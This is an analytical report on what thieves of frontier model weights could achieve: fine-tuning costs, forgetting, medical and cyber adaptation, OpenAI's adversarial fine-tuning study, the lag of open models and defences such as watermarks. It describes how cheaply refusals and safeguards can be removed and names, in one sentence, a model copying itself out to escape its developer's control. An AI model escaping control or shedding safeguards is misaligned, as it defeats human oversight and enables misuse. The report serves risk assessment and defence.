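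Adding a penalty for KL divergence from the original model directly limits how far training can move it. Song and colleagues tested several penalty strengths while training their 0.76-billion-parameter model on mathematics with RL. Stronger penalties preserved more of what the model had learned earlier, but the strongest substantially reduced its gains in mathematics. The penalty requires the original model's probabilities for every token. Full fine-tuning therefore needs a second copy of the weights in memory, which takes another 1 to 2 TB for a model the size of Kimi K2.5. With LoRA, the program can switch off the adapter and calculate these probabilities from the frozen weights.

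Mixing in old data worked better in the same experiments. When up to 5% of the training tokens came from general text, code and worked reasoning, the model kept about the same accuracy in mathematics. Its loss on held-out text of that kind fell below its starting value, whereas ordinary RL raised that loss. Its scores on science questions also generally improved. However, its pass@1 in programming fell as the share of old data rose. Ending the mixing halfway through training recovered some of that accuracy but lost part of the protection.

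A thief could use public text in place of the developer's pretraining data, but the conversations and tool sessions used to train the finished model's behaviour are mostly private. The stolen model could generate substitutes before further training, though these would cover only the behaviours the thief thought to ask for.

LoRA preserves more of a model's existing abilities than full fine-tuning but learns less from the new data, according to *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, a 2024 paper by Biderman and colleagues that Rofin and colleagues cite. Later work found that LoRA learns nearly as well as full fine-tuning when the dataset is small. LoRA does not reliably prevent damage, since Schreiber and Goldstein used it throughout and still saw emergent misalignment. A more practical benefit is that someone could switch the adapter on for the specialised job and use the original model for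 everything else, which contains the damage unless a task needs both.

A model trained with RL usually forgets less than one trained with SFT for the same gain, at least when the SFT data is a modest set of examples from an unrelated teacher. RL needs a reliable checker and far more computing power. SFT on solutions close to what the model would have written itself prevents some of the same forgetting and costs less.

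### Regressions that nobody looks for

A developer that trains a frontier model tests it constantly, partly on private collections of tasks and on records of how earlier versions failed. The weights file doesn't include these tasks or records. A thief who adapts the model for programming would naturally test programming, and would find out that the model had become worse at Arabic or long conversations only when somebody ran into the problem. Legitimate companies have the same problem. Composer 2's published scores, for example, don't measure what Kimi K2.5 lost outside programming.

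Public tests can detect much of the damage. The six that Shenfeld and colleagues used include MMLU for general knowledge, IFEval for following instructions, TruthfulQA for resisting common falsehoods and HumanEval for writing short programs. Someone adapting the weights could add MASK for honesty and Terminal-Bench for using tools. Repeated attempts at the same problems would show whether pass@k had fallen.

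Averaging the results would hide much of what these tests find. *TMS* (2026) uses a forgetting score that counts only the losses:

F = (1/n) · Σ min(Δ, 0)

Here n is the number of tests and Δ is the change on each one. If four tests change by +10, −2, −6 and 0 points, the average change is +0.5, which suggests that nothing went wrong, but the forgetting score is −2.

The older tests also make losses hard to see, because the best models score close to 100% on many of them. A drop from 99% to 97% looks trivial but triples the number of errors. Latent changes are even harder to detect, because a fixed set of questions may not include the prompts that reveal them.

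The thief has the original model, so they can give it and the fine-tuned version the same few thousand ordinary requests and compare the answers. This would reveal changes that no benchmark covers, but somebody would still have to read the answers and judge which version was right.

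## What can be added in specialist and dangerous fields?

RL works well in mathematics and programming because software can check the answers. In medicine, law or a less common language, it often matters more to know the right facts, which a finished model may never have learned. Someone adapting the model can teach it these facts through continued pretraining or SFT, or skip training and give it documents containing them with each question.

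### Training facts in or looking them up

Retrieval gives a model information without training it. Search software finds passages relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt, and the model uses them to answer. Because the weights don't change, retrieval causes no regressions, but it adds tokens to every request.

*From Memorization to Absorption* (2026) describes weaknesses in both retrieval and continued pretraining. Retrieval depends on the model recognizing that it needs to look something up, and a model with partial knowledge may give a confident wrong answer instead. After continued pretraining on raw documents, models often memorize the text but cannot recall the facts or reason with them. *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime* (2025) cites one earlier study in which retrieval beat next-token training on new facts, and another in which retrieval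 and fine-tuning worked best together.

The next table, from *Read the Docs Before Rewriting* (2025), shows how training methods can add to one another when a model is trained to turn users' questions into better search queries in specialist fields. The final answers are scored out of 100.

| Test | No extra training | Continued pretraining | SFT | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRCQA | 42.8 | 48.9 | 52.6 | 62.2 |
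| SyllabusQA | 46.2 | 47.5 | 49.2 | 51.7 |
| FintextQA | 46.8 | 48.1 | 49.4 | 50.5 |

SFT helped more than continued pretraining on every test, and the combination helped most, but only SRCQA shows a large gain.

Continued pretraining can also ruin a finished model. In *IKnow* (2025), a small finished Llama model scored 34.7 on questions about a set of documents. Plain next-token training of all its weights cut the score to 0.2, while the same training through a LoRA raised it to 37.2. Rewriting the documents as instruction-style exercises avoided the collapse and beat plain text in 19 of 24 comparisons, but it produced no consistent gain on a small Qwen3 model.

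### What medical training adds

Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, adapted three finished models to German medicine. They filtered 5.1 billion words of medical text out of 235 billion words of German web pages and trained each model on the medical text twice. They then merged each model's weights with those of its original version, mainly to recover the ability to follow instructions. The table gives average scores on four German medical tests.

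| Model | Original | After continued pretraining | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 49.7 | 56.3 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 59.1 | 64.9 | 65.3 |
| Mistral Small, 24 billion | 71.9 | 73.5 | 74.9 |

The smaller models gained about six points from continued pretraining. The largest gained 1.6 points, which is about the size of the standard error and could be chance. The original 24-billion-parameter model still beat both adapted smaller models by more than six points. Merging only partly restored instruction following, and the adapted models sometimes mixed languages and gave longer answers than before.

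Such training would be cheap even on a very large model. At 1.5 tokens per word, two passes over the German text come to about 15 billion tokens. Training a model with 32 billion active parameters on that many tokens would take roughly 2,000 GPU-hours, or $4,000, at the speed Nvidia measured in its own SFT. A thief would still need enough GPUs to hold the model, and a frontier model may already contain most of the information in such a collection.

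*VM14K* (2025), a Vietnamese medical benchmark, found that models with 70 billion parameters generally beat those with 8 billion, and that the best results came from models that were both large and specialized. One 8-billion-parameter medical model still scored near the top.

### Specialists and newer general models

*Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) compared 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks and ranked them by win rate, a weighted measure of how often a model outscores the others. The next table compares specialist models with the general models they came from, on tasks with checkable answers.

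| Specialist | Starting model | Starting model's win rate | Specialist's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | Gemma 3 4B | 32.1% | 37.8% |
| MedGemma 27B | Gemma 3 27B | 46.1% | 50.2% |
| AntAngelMed 100B | Ling Flash 2.0 | 51.7% | 55.2% |
| Baichuan-M2 32B | Qwen2.5 32B | 50.0% | 55.2% |
| Baichuan-M3 235B | Qwen3 235B Thinking | 60.3% | 59.8% |

Most specialists improved on their starting model by four to six points, but the specialist built on the strongest starting model did not improve at all. Two of the gains are doubtful. In another table in the same paper, AntAngelMed is only 0.2 points ahead of Ling Flash. Baichuan-M2 was also trained to reason at length, and its starting model was not, so its gain doesn't come only from medical training.

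Qwen3 30B-A3B, a general model, narrowly beat Baichuan-M2 on the checkable tasks, with 55.9%. Alibaba released the first version of Qwen3 30B-A3B in April 2025, about four months before Baichuan released M2, so a free general model had caught up with the specialist model before the specialist came out. Similarly, BioMistral, an English-language medical model from February 2024, scored lower on the German tests than a plain Mistral model of the same size released three months later, though BioMistral's English training data put it at a disadvantage there.

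The specialists did better on open-ended questions graded by other language models. Baichuan-M2 beat the newer Qwen3 model by 47.6% to 41.3%, and Baichuan-M3 beat its own starting model by 56.8% to 51.6%. Medical training may still help a strong model with advice and explanation, where its developer had no simple way to check answers during training. A model that writes in a style the graders like would also score well, so these scores are weaker evidence than scores on checkable questions. OpenAI's best general model led all the specialists on both kinds of task, while Google's led them only on the checkable ones.

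Other medical comparisons are less favourable to specialist models. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025), which tests the critical reading of biomedical articles, found that general models matched their specialized versions and sometimes beat them. *Evaluation of Medical Vision Language Models HuluMed and MedGemma* (2026) tested models on wound photographs they had not seen. ChatGPT scored 72.5% and Claude 62.1%, both ahead of the specialist models, and neither version of MedGemma beat the Gemma 3 model it came from. In *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025), specialist models often did better than general ones on the kinds of image they had trained on, but did poorly on rare kinds.

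These specialists are mostly small models, and the general models that beat them are much larger, so the results are a poor guide to how much a frontier model would gain from the same training. Warner and colleagues expect that adapting the strongest general models would produce further gains, but they did not test this.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

Some of the specialist knowledge a thief might want is dangerous, so developers have reason to measure how much of it further training could add. The most detailed public study is OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025), which examined how dangerous gpt-oss-120b could become if a skilled adversary trained it further for biology or cyber operations. OpenAI did the study before publishing the model's weights and used the results in deciding whether to publish them.

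OpenAI's researchers assumed an adversary who could not build such a model from scratch but could spend millions of dollars on computing power. They used OpenAI's reinforcement learning software, which few outsiders could match, and compared the result with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches "High" capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, towards creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below that level. On OpenAI's biology tests, an adversarially trained version of gpt-oss scored one point above o3 on one test and below it on the others. In cyber operations, o3 matched or beat this version on every test. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the adversarially trained version did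 not reach High in either field, and OpenAI released gpt-oss.

In four further biology evaluations run by SecureBio, an outside non-profit that studies biological risks, gpt-oss came closer to o3. On average, it performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already freely available. They had not given the other open models the same training, so the comparison understates what an adversary could do with those models.

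METR (2025) reviewed the method for OpenAI under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over what METR published. OpenAI adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, including most of those METR considered urgent. It did not publish its criteria for High, although it told METR that it had internal thresholds for biology. The missing criteria matter because o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four earlier biology tests, falling short only at finding errors in laboratory procedures. o3 also scored below the experts on a troubleshooting test that OpenAI added later. Outsiders therefore cannot easily check the judgement that o3 was below High, or the conclusion that gpt-oss was too.

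The study also set limits on the adversary. METR was not asked to consider an adversary with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, such as a company that retrained the model extensively. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used small sets of training tasks and simple tools, and that further pretraining might have added knowledge that RL could not. A state with a stolen model could exceed all of these limits.

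### Refusing and not knowing

A model can fail a dangerous question because it refuses to answer or because it doesn't know the answer. A test that records only failures does not separate the two causes. Suppose a released model refuses 90 of 100 questions and answers 8 of the others correctly. Once its refusals are removed, it gets 60 right, and after training on the subject it gets 64. The total gain is 56 points, but only 4 of them reflect new ability.

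To separate the effect of removing refusals from that of training in the dangerous fields, Wallace and colleagues also tested a version of gpt-oss that had lost its refusals but received no such training. Most of the gain in biology came from the loss of refusals and from web browsing, which let the model look up information, though they report some increase in ability too. On one of their biology tests, the released model scored zero because it refused every question, while the fully trained version beat the expert baseline. Comparing only those two scores would therefore overstate how much the model learned from training.

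It is also easier to remove a model's refusals than to teach it knowledge it lacks. Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at RAND, says in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that her team found removing the safeguards of open-weight models "pretty trivial and low-cost". *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites work on models whose developers had left dangerous material out of pretraining. Restoring what these models had missed took orders of magnitude more fine-tuning compute than undoing safeguards added in post-training. That much compute can still be affordable, however, because removing safeguards costs so little.

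The paper's experiments concern models of protein sequences, which are much smaller than frontier language models. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made these models worse at modelling viral proteins but not others. The UK's AI Security Institute, which worked on the study, concludes in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) that this protection does not necessarily survive fine-tuning. Mild filtering may have little effect even before fine-tuning. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biology-related data in gpt-oss's pretraining, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which had no such reduction.

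Some of a closed model's safeguards are separate programs, called classifiers, that screen requests and answers. A thief who took only the weights would not have them. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of one OpenAI checkpoint with different safeguards. An early version without the biological classifiers rarely refused one set of dangerous requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all of them. SecureBio found mixed changes in biological ability compared with earlier models and no clear jump.

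A low refusal rate is weak evidence that a model is dangerous. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* covers 52 models, whose refusal rates for dangerous biology requests ranged from under 10% to almost 100%. Many of the models that refused least were old or small and probably had less useful knowledge to provide.

### Why cyber operations and biology differ

Software can check the results of many cyber tasks. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model has to find a hidden piece of text in a deliberately flawed program, and a computer can check its answer immediately. RL can therefore train the skill directly, as it can in programming.

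Most laboratory work offers no such check. An experiment takes time, materials and skill, and a failure may have many causes. Wallace and colleagues therefore relied mostly on written questions that stand in for steps of the work, such as finding a mistake in a procedure. RL on such questions teaches a model to write better answers about experiments, which is not the same as helping someone carry them out.

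In OpenAI's study, however, training raised biological ability more than cyber ability. The cyber score improved only slightly, within the margin of error. The original model had never refused the cyber tests, so training had no refusals to remove, and browsing gave useful information only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses as an agent, such as poor time management, misuse of tools and giving up too early. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively in agent skills, so there was little room to improve them.

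Repeated attempts were an inefficient way to close the gap. Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level exercise to solve 75% of them. An attacker can make that many attempts offline but would risk discovery on a live system. On the hardest tests, which simulate a small network, every model including o3 scored 0% without hints, so tasks that hard would have been useless for RL.

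More RL could still raise cyber ability. OpenAI trained on a few hundred exercises, while Cursor used far more tasks and computing power to improve Kimi K2.5 at coding. An adapter with a large budget and plenty of suitable tasks could probably go further in cyber operations than OpenAI did. In biology, more computing power would not fix the shortage of reliable checkers.

### What has changed since 2025

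Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without comparable evaluations. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposes four approaches to testing suited to open-weight models. It reports that only one of the 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026 met all four, and that most met none.

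The results published in 2026 are less detailed than OpenAI's. In *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta judged that releasing its programming model was unlikely to add to the risk of a chemical or biological catastrophe. Guerra says that the open-weight models RAND tested had biological capabilities "quite comparable" to those of frontier models. OpenAI had found the gap between an adapted open model and its best closed model reassuring. If Guerra is right, that gap has narrowed, though she gives no scores in her interview.

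Guerra adds that getting information out of a model is one small step in carrying out an attack, which also requires materials, laboratory work and a way to release the agent. Researchers cannot safely test the whole process, so nobody knows how much a higher score on written questions would help an attacker.

Frontier models' abilities before fine-tuning have changed more than the effect of the training a thief could add. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, released in July 2025, as High in biology before anyone had tried to fine-tune it for harm. A thief with the weights of a model at that level could cross the threshold by removing its refusals, without adding any biological ability.

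## What does a stolen model offer that a freely downloadable one does not?

Anyone can download a strong open-weight model and train it further. A stolen model should therefore be compared with the best open-weight model after the same post-training. The thief starts from a better model, and that advantage lasts until a developer releases the weights of one as good.

Further training may narrow the difference, because the weaker model has more room to improve. When Ficek and colleagues trained two Nvidia models on the same teacher's examples, the larger model's lead on the 2025 informatics olympiad shrank from 23.8 points to 4.0. The lead was nearly 13 points when the larger model learned from a better teacher. Someone with a free model and a good teacher can therefore close much of the gap.

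### How far behind open models are

In May 2026 Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. An earlier Epoch AI estimate using the same index was three months.

The newest general figures come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which uses an index from Artificial Analysis to find when a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score. On 3 December 2026 the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

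The lag depends partly on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and the lag has grown by a day every day since. It will shrink again when someone releases a better open model. Raschka's figures for the lag at release follow no steady trend, with 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3.

Open models tend to be further behind on cyber tasks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts two Chinese models 4 to 7 months behind. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. In a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats the second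 result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed. By November it may have widened again. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a lag of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3 on Epoch AI's cyber index. The two studies used different tests, so the difference between their results is weak evidence of a trend.

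The lag could also grow because Chinese developers, who make most of the leading open models, are finding it harder to rent chips and to distil American models. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* suggests the lag could reach nine months. Raschka's later figure of 93 days doesn't yet support that projection.

### What a lag in months leaves out

The lag between open and closed models is the time since a closed model first scored as high as today's best open one, so it doesn't show how much better the best closed model is now. In June 2026, the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's main index, a level that a closed model had reached 3.4 months earlier (yaroslavvb, 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?*). The best closed model, Claude Fable 5, was already at 60.

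Epoch AI's figures have the same mismatch. They put the lag at four months, but the average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

An average over many benchmarks can also obscure a large gap in one field. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test about furniture assembly. According to The Decoder, a joint British and American evaluation in August found that Kimi K3 was the best open model on cyber tasks but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. Kimi K3 could not reach the hardest levels of a test based on 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser.

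Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports on a test in which AISI built a simulated company network with strong protections and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, a few months older, failed every time. An open model as good as GPT-5.6 Sol would score only slightly below the Astra models on a general index but would fail at this task.

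The result calls for some caution because the network had no human defenders and a configuration mistake gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. AISI also switched off the models' safeguards, so the test is a better guide to what a stolen copy could do than to what customers can do with the public product.

Other tests show a much smaller gap. In November the evaluation company Vals ran several models against two simulated corporate networks, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which cites a Wired story. An OpenAI model available only to approved partners met 81% of the goals, and a free DeepSeek model met 73%. In the harder scenario, the OpenAI model met 27 of 31 goals and DeepSeek met 21. The gap between open and closed models thus seems to be largest on the hardest tasks, where a thief would also have the most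 reason to want the better model.

### How long the advantage lasts

A rough formula gives the time a thief has before a free model catches up:

D = L − a − s

Here L is the lag in months between a closed model's release and the release of an equally good open one. The age a is how long the model had been public when the thief took it, and is negative if the developer had not yet released it. The time the thief needs to get the model running and adapt it is s. The table uses lags from the estimates above and made-up values for a and s.

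| Case | L | a | s | Months left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released model, general use | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Released model, cyber tasks | 7 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Released model, if the lag grows to nine months | 9 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Unreleased model, stolen three months before its release | 4 | −3 | 1 | 6 |

A thief who steals a model that has been on sale for a while could lose most of its advantage over open models while setting it up. An unreleased model would give a longer lead. Raschka notes that developers may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the gap between open models and the best unreleased ones is probably larger than any published estimate of the lag.

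AISI regards the lag between closed and freely downloadable models as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Someone who stole one of those models would have its abilities immediately.

Paying customers can already use a model that is on sale, so stealing it mainly lets the thief avoid refusals, monitoring and bans. Freely downloadable models already offer much of that freedom. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports a test by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or sensitive biology tasks it was given. Missing safeguards are therefore a weak reason to steal a model unless it can do something that free ones can't.

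A free model also does many jobs reliably enough that a better one would add little. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast, whereas nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work.

### Three holders

How much a thief can do in the time available depends on hardware, staff and training tasks. Nobody has publicly documented any of the three cases below, so they are inferred from the resources legitimate work requires. The table shows how long clusters of three sizes would take to supply the GPU-hours estimated earlier for a 550-billion-parameter model and for Cursor's training of Composer 2. For reinforcement learning (RL), the GPU-hours cover only generating the model's attempts at the training tasks.

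| Training | GPU-hours | 8 GPUs | 256 GPUs | 10,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 steps of RL | 4,700 | 24 days | 18 hours | half an hour |
| 1,000 steps of RL | 120,000 | 21 months | 20 days | 12 hours |
| As many attempts as DeepSeek's R1-Zero | 630,000 | 9 years | 3 months | 3 days |
| Composer 2, if the unverified $26 million is right | 13 million | 185 years | 6 years | 8 weeks |

The last column is calculated as if the work divided perfectly among the GPUs. In practice, RL has to wait for long attempts to finish no matter how many GPUs there are, so the shorter runs would take days.

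A criminal group might have only one server, but a server with eight of the newest GPUs can hold a trillion-parameter model at reduced precision, although a larger or unusually built model might not fit or might need new software. The group could use the model as it is or train a small LoRA on example answers for a narrow job. It could probably also afford to remove the model's refusals, since Guerra's team at RAND found that this was cheap on open models.

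RL would be mostly out of reach for the group. Even the 39-step run that added only 1.8 points to Nvidia's smaller model would occupy the server for 24 days. A run of 1,000 steps would take far longer than the advantage would last. The group would also have few people to build tasks and checkers or to find out why a run had failed.

This holder gains the least from adapting a stolen model, because it could download an open model for free instead. Vals spent about $2 to $3 on each attempt with DeepSeek, compared with $17 to $46 for the OpenAI model. The exception is a task like AISI's hardened network, if the newest closed models can do it and no open one can. In that case, the holder would benefit from the stolen model's existing ability, with little or no training.

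A company with a few hundred GPUs could fine-tune all the weights of a trillion-parameter model, and could continue the model's pretraining on a neglected field in less than a day. In a month, 256 GPUs provide about 184,000 GPU-hours, worth some $370,000 at $2 each, which is more than the $294,000 of compute used in DeepSeek's reasoning run. If the company stole a base checkpoint and could keep its GPUs busy for several months, it could add most of a finished model's reasoning ability.

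The company's main limits would be the cost of training tasks and the need for secrecy. At the usual prices, 1,000 good tasks would cost more than the month's computing. The company could not openly sell a product built on the stolen model, send the model to a hosted training service, or hire widely for the project. Cursor adapted an open model with the developer's permission and nearly matched the best closed models on Cursor's own test. A company with customers to lose would usually do better to take that route, even if its product ended up slightly worse.

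**A state-backed laboratory with a large cluster.** A laboratory with 10,000 GPUs, its own environments and experienced staff could use every method in the table. It could continue RL on a stolen finished model, teach it fields that the developer had neglected, and use it as a teacher for its own models. A stolen model is a better teacher than one behind a paid service because the laboratory can read its full reasoning and needs no accounts that the developer could ban.

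Such a laboratory would probably already have a model of its own only some months behind, so the theft would move it ahead by those months. Its finished model would also have little room left to improve in the skills that developers train hardest. Chips would also limit a Chinese laboratory. Tom's Hardware gives Huawei's coming Ascend 950DT chip 144 gigabytes of memory, half as much as Nvidia's Rubin R200, so holding a trillion-parameter model for full fine-tuning would take at least 116 of the Huawei chips. The Huawei chip also does 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, compared with 50 quadrillion for Rubin when running a model. Everything in the table would therefore take longer on Chinese chips, and some of the stolen model's software might have to be rewritten to run on them.

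### Are the weights most of the value?

People who worry most about theft stress that the weights contain the results of everything the developer spent. Others argue that a copy of the weights loses its value quickly if its holder can't make the next version.

Spending figures support parts of both arguments. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate how much of three developers' research computing went into the final training runs for their released models.

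| Developer | Period | Research computing | Share spent on final runs | Final runs, in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| MiniMax | year to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |
| Z.ai | year to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. Someone who stole an OpenAI model in 2024 would have had the benefit of that spending in one file. But the file doesn't record which experiments worked, so a thief who wanted to produce a successor would still need a research programme. A company like Z.ai would save roughly $27 million a year in final runs by stealing a model instead of training one, but it would still have good reason to spend much of the other $189 million.

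Denain and Wu also consider whether followers can skip some experiments by learning from the leaders. If so, followers should spend a larger share on final runs than OpenAI does. MiniMax's share is larger, and Z.ai's is barely larger. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and has wide margins of error. MiniMax's share also falls to about 12% without its video models. But a stolen model would be unusually good to learn from. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude, and someone with the weights could generate as many as they wanted.

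What strikes me as the more telling comparison is between the totals.

Z.ai spent about a twenty-third as much as OpenAI, over a partly later period, and later made some of the best open models. If a follower can get within months of the leaders on that budget, stealing a released model saves it only a short wait.

Banerjee reaches a similar conclusion in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short post that he calls hastily written. He finds several of the possible motives weak. Selling access to the public would be unprofitable because the thief could not match the original developer's prices. The weights reveal the architecture but few of the research methods. Another state might pay $100 million or more for a copy, but Banerjee doubts that it would be worth that much while open models are only months behind. Activists might steal a model to publish it for ideological reasons, but he thinks this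 very unlikely.

He does not dismiss other motives. A thief could remove the safeguards and misuse the model, or a model could copy itself out to escape its developer's control. He sees the most strategic value in an unreleased model that speeds up AI research. If such a model made researchers five times as productive, a lagging country could use it to build its own successors to the model. The figure of five is hypothetical, but his argument is an answer to the objection that weights soon become outdated, because this thief would use them to gain the ability to build better ones.

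The evidence suggests that a released model's weights become outdated quickly. But the weights of an unreleased model that substantially speeds up research could be far more valuable than a lead of a few months would imply.

### What defenders can still affect

A developer can't recall a stolen file, but others can still make it harder to run and adapt. Large-scale training needs many chips in one place, and governments have some control over who can rent them. Tom's Hardware reports that the US Commerce Department has tightened its rules on data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies, and that the region now has spare capacity. It also says Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases for lack of chips. Such rules could slow a state-backed laboratory's long RL runs, but they would do little to stop a criminal group from using the model unmodified, which takes only one server.

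Hosted training services are another point of control because they supply the machines and software that small teams lack. Checking where uploaded models came from would push thieves towards slower and more expensive private hardware. The check would work best against criminal groups and companies, since state-backed laboratories have their own machines.

Tracing can help establish that a model is stolen and where it came from. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train a model to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase, then try the phrase on any suspicious public service. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested a forensic watermark in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*. This is a hidden mark in the weights that records when and where the developer stored that copy. It adds almost no overhead and could show which data centre the thief had broken into.

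Brown and colleagues could still recover the whole message from the mark without errors after a short run of supervised fine-tuning on a small model. They did not test deliberate attempts to remove the mark, and their run was much shorter than continued pretraining or a long course of RL, so it is unknown whether a mark would survive in a heavily adapted model. Investigators also need a copy of the weights to read the mark. If a thief keeps the model on private machines, investigators cannot use the mark or the secret phrase to identify it.
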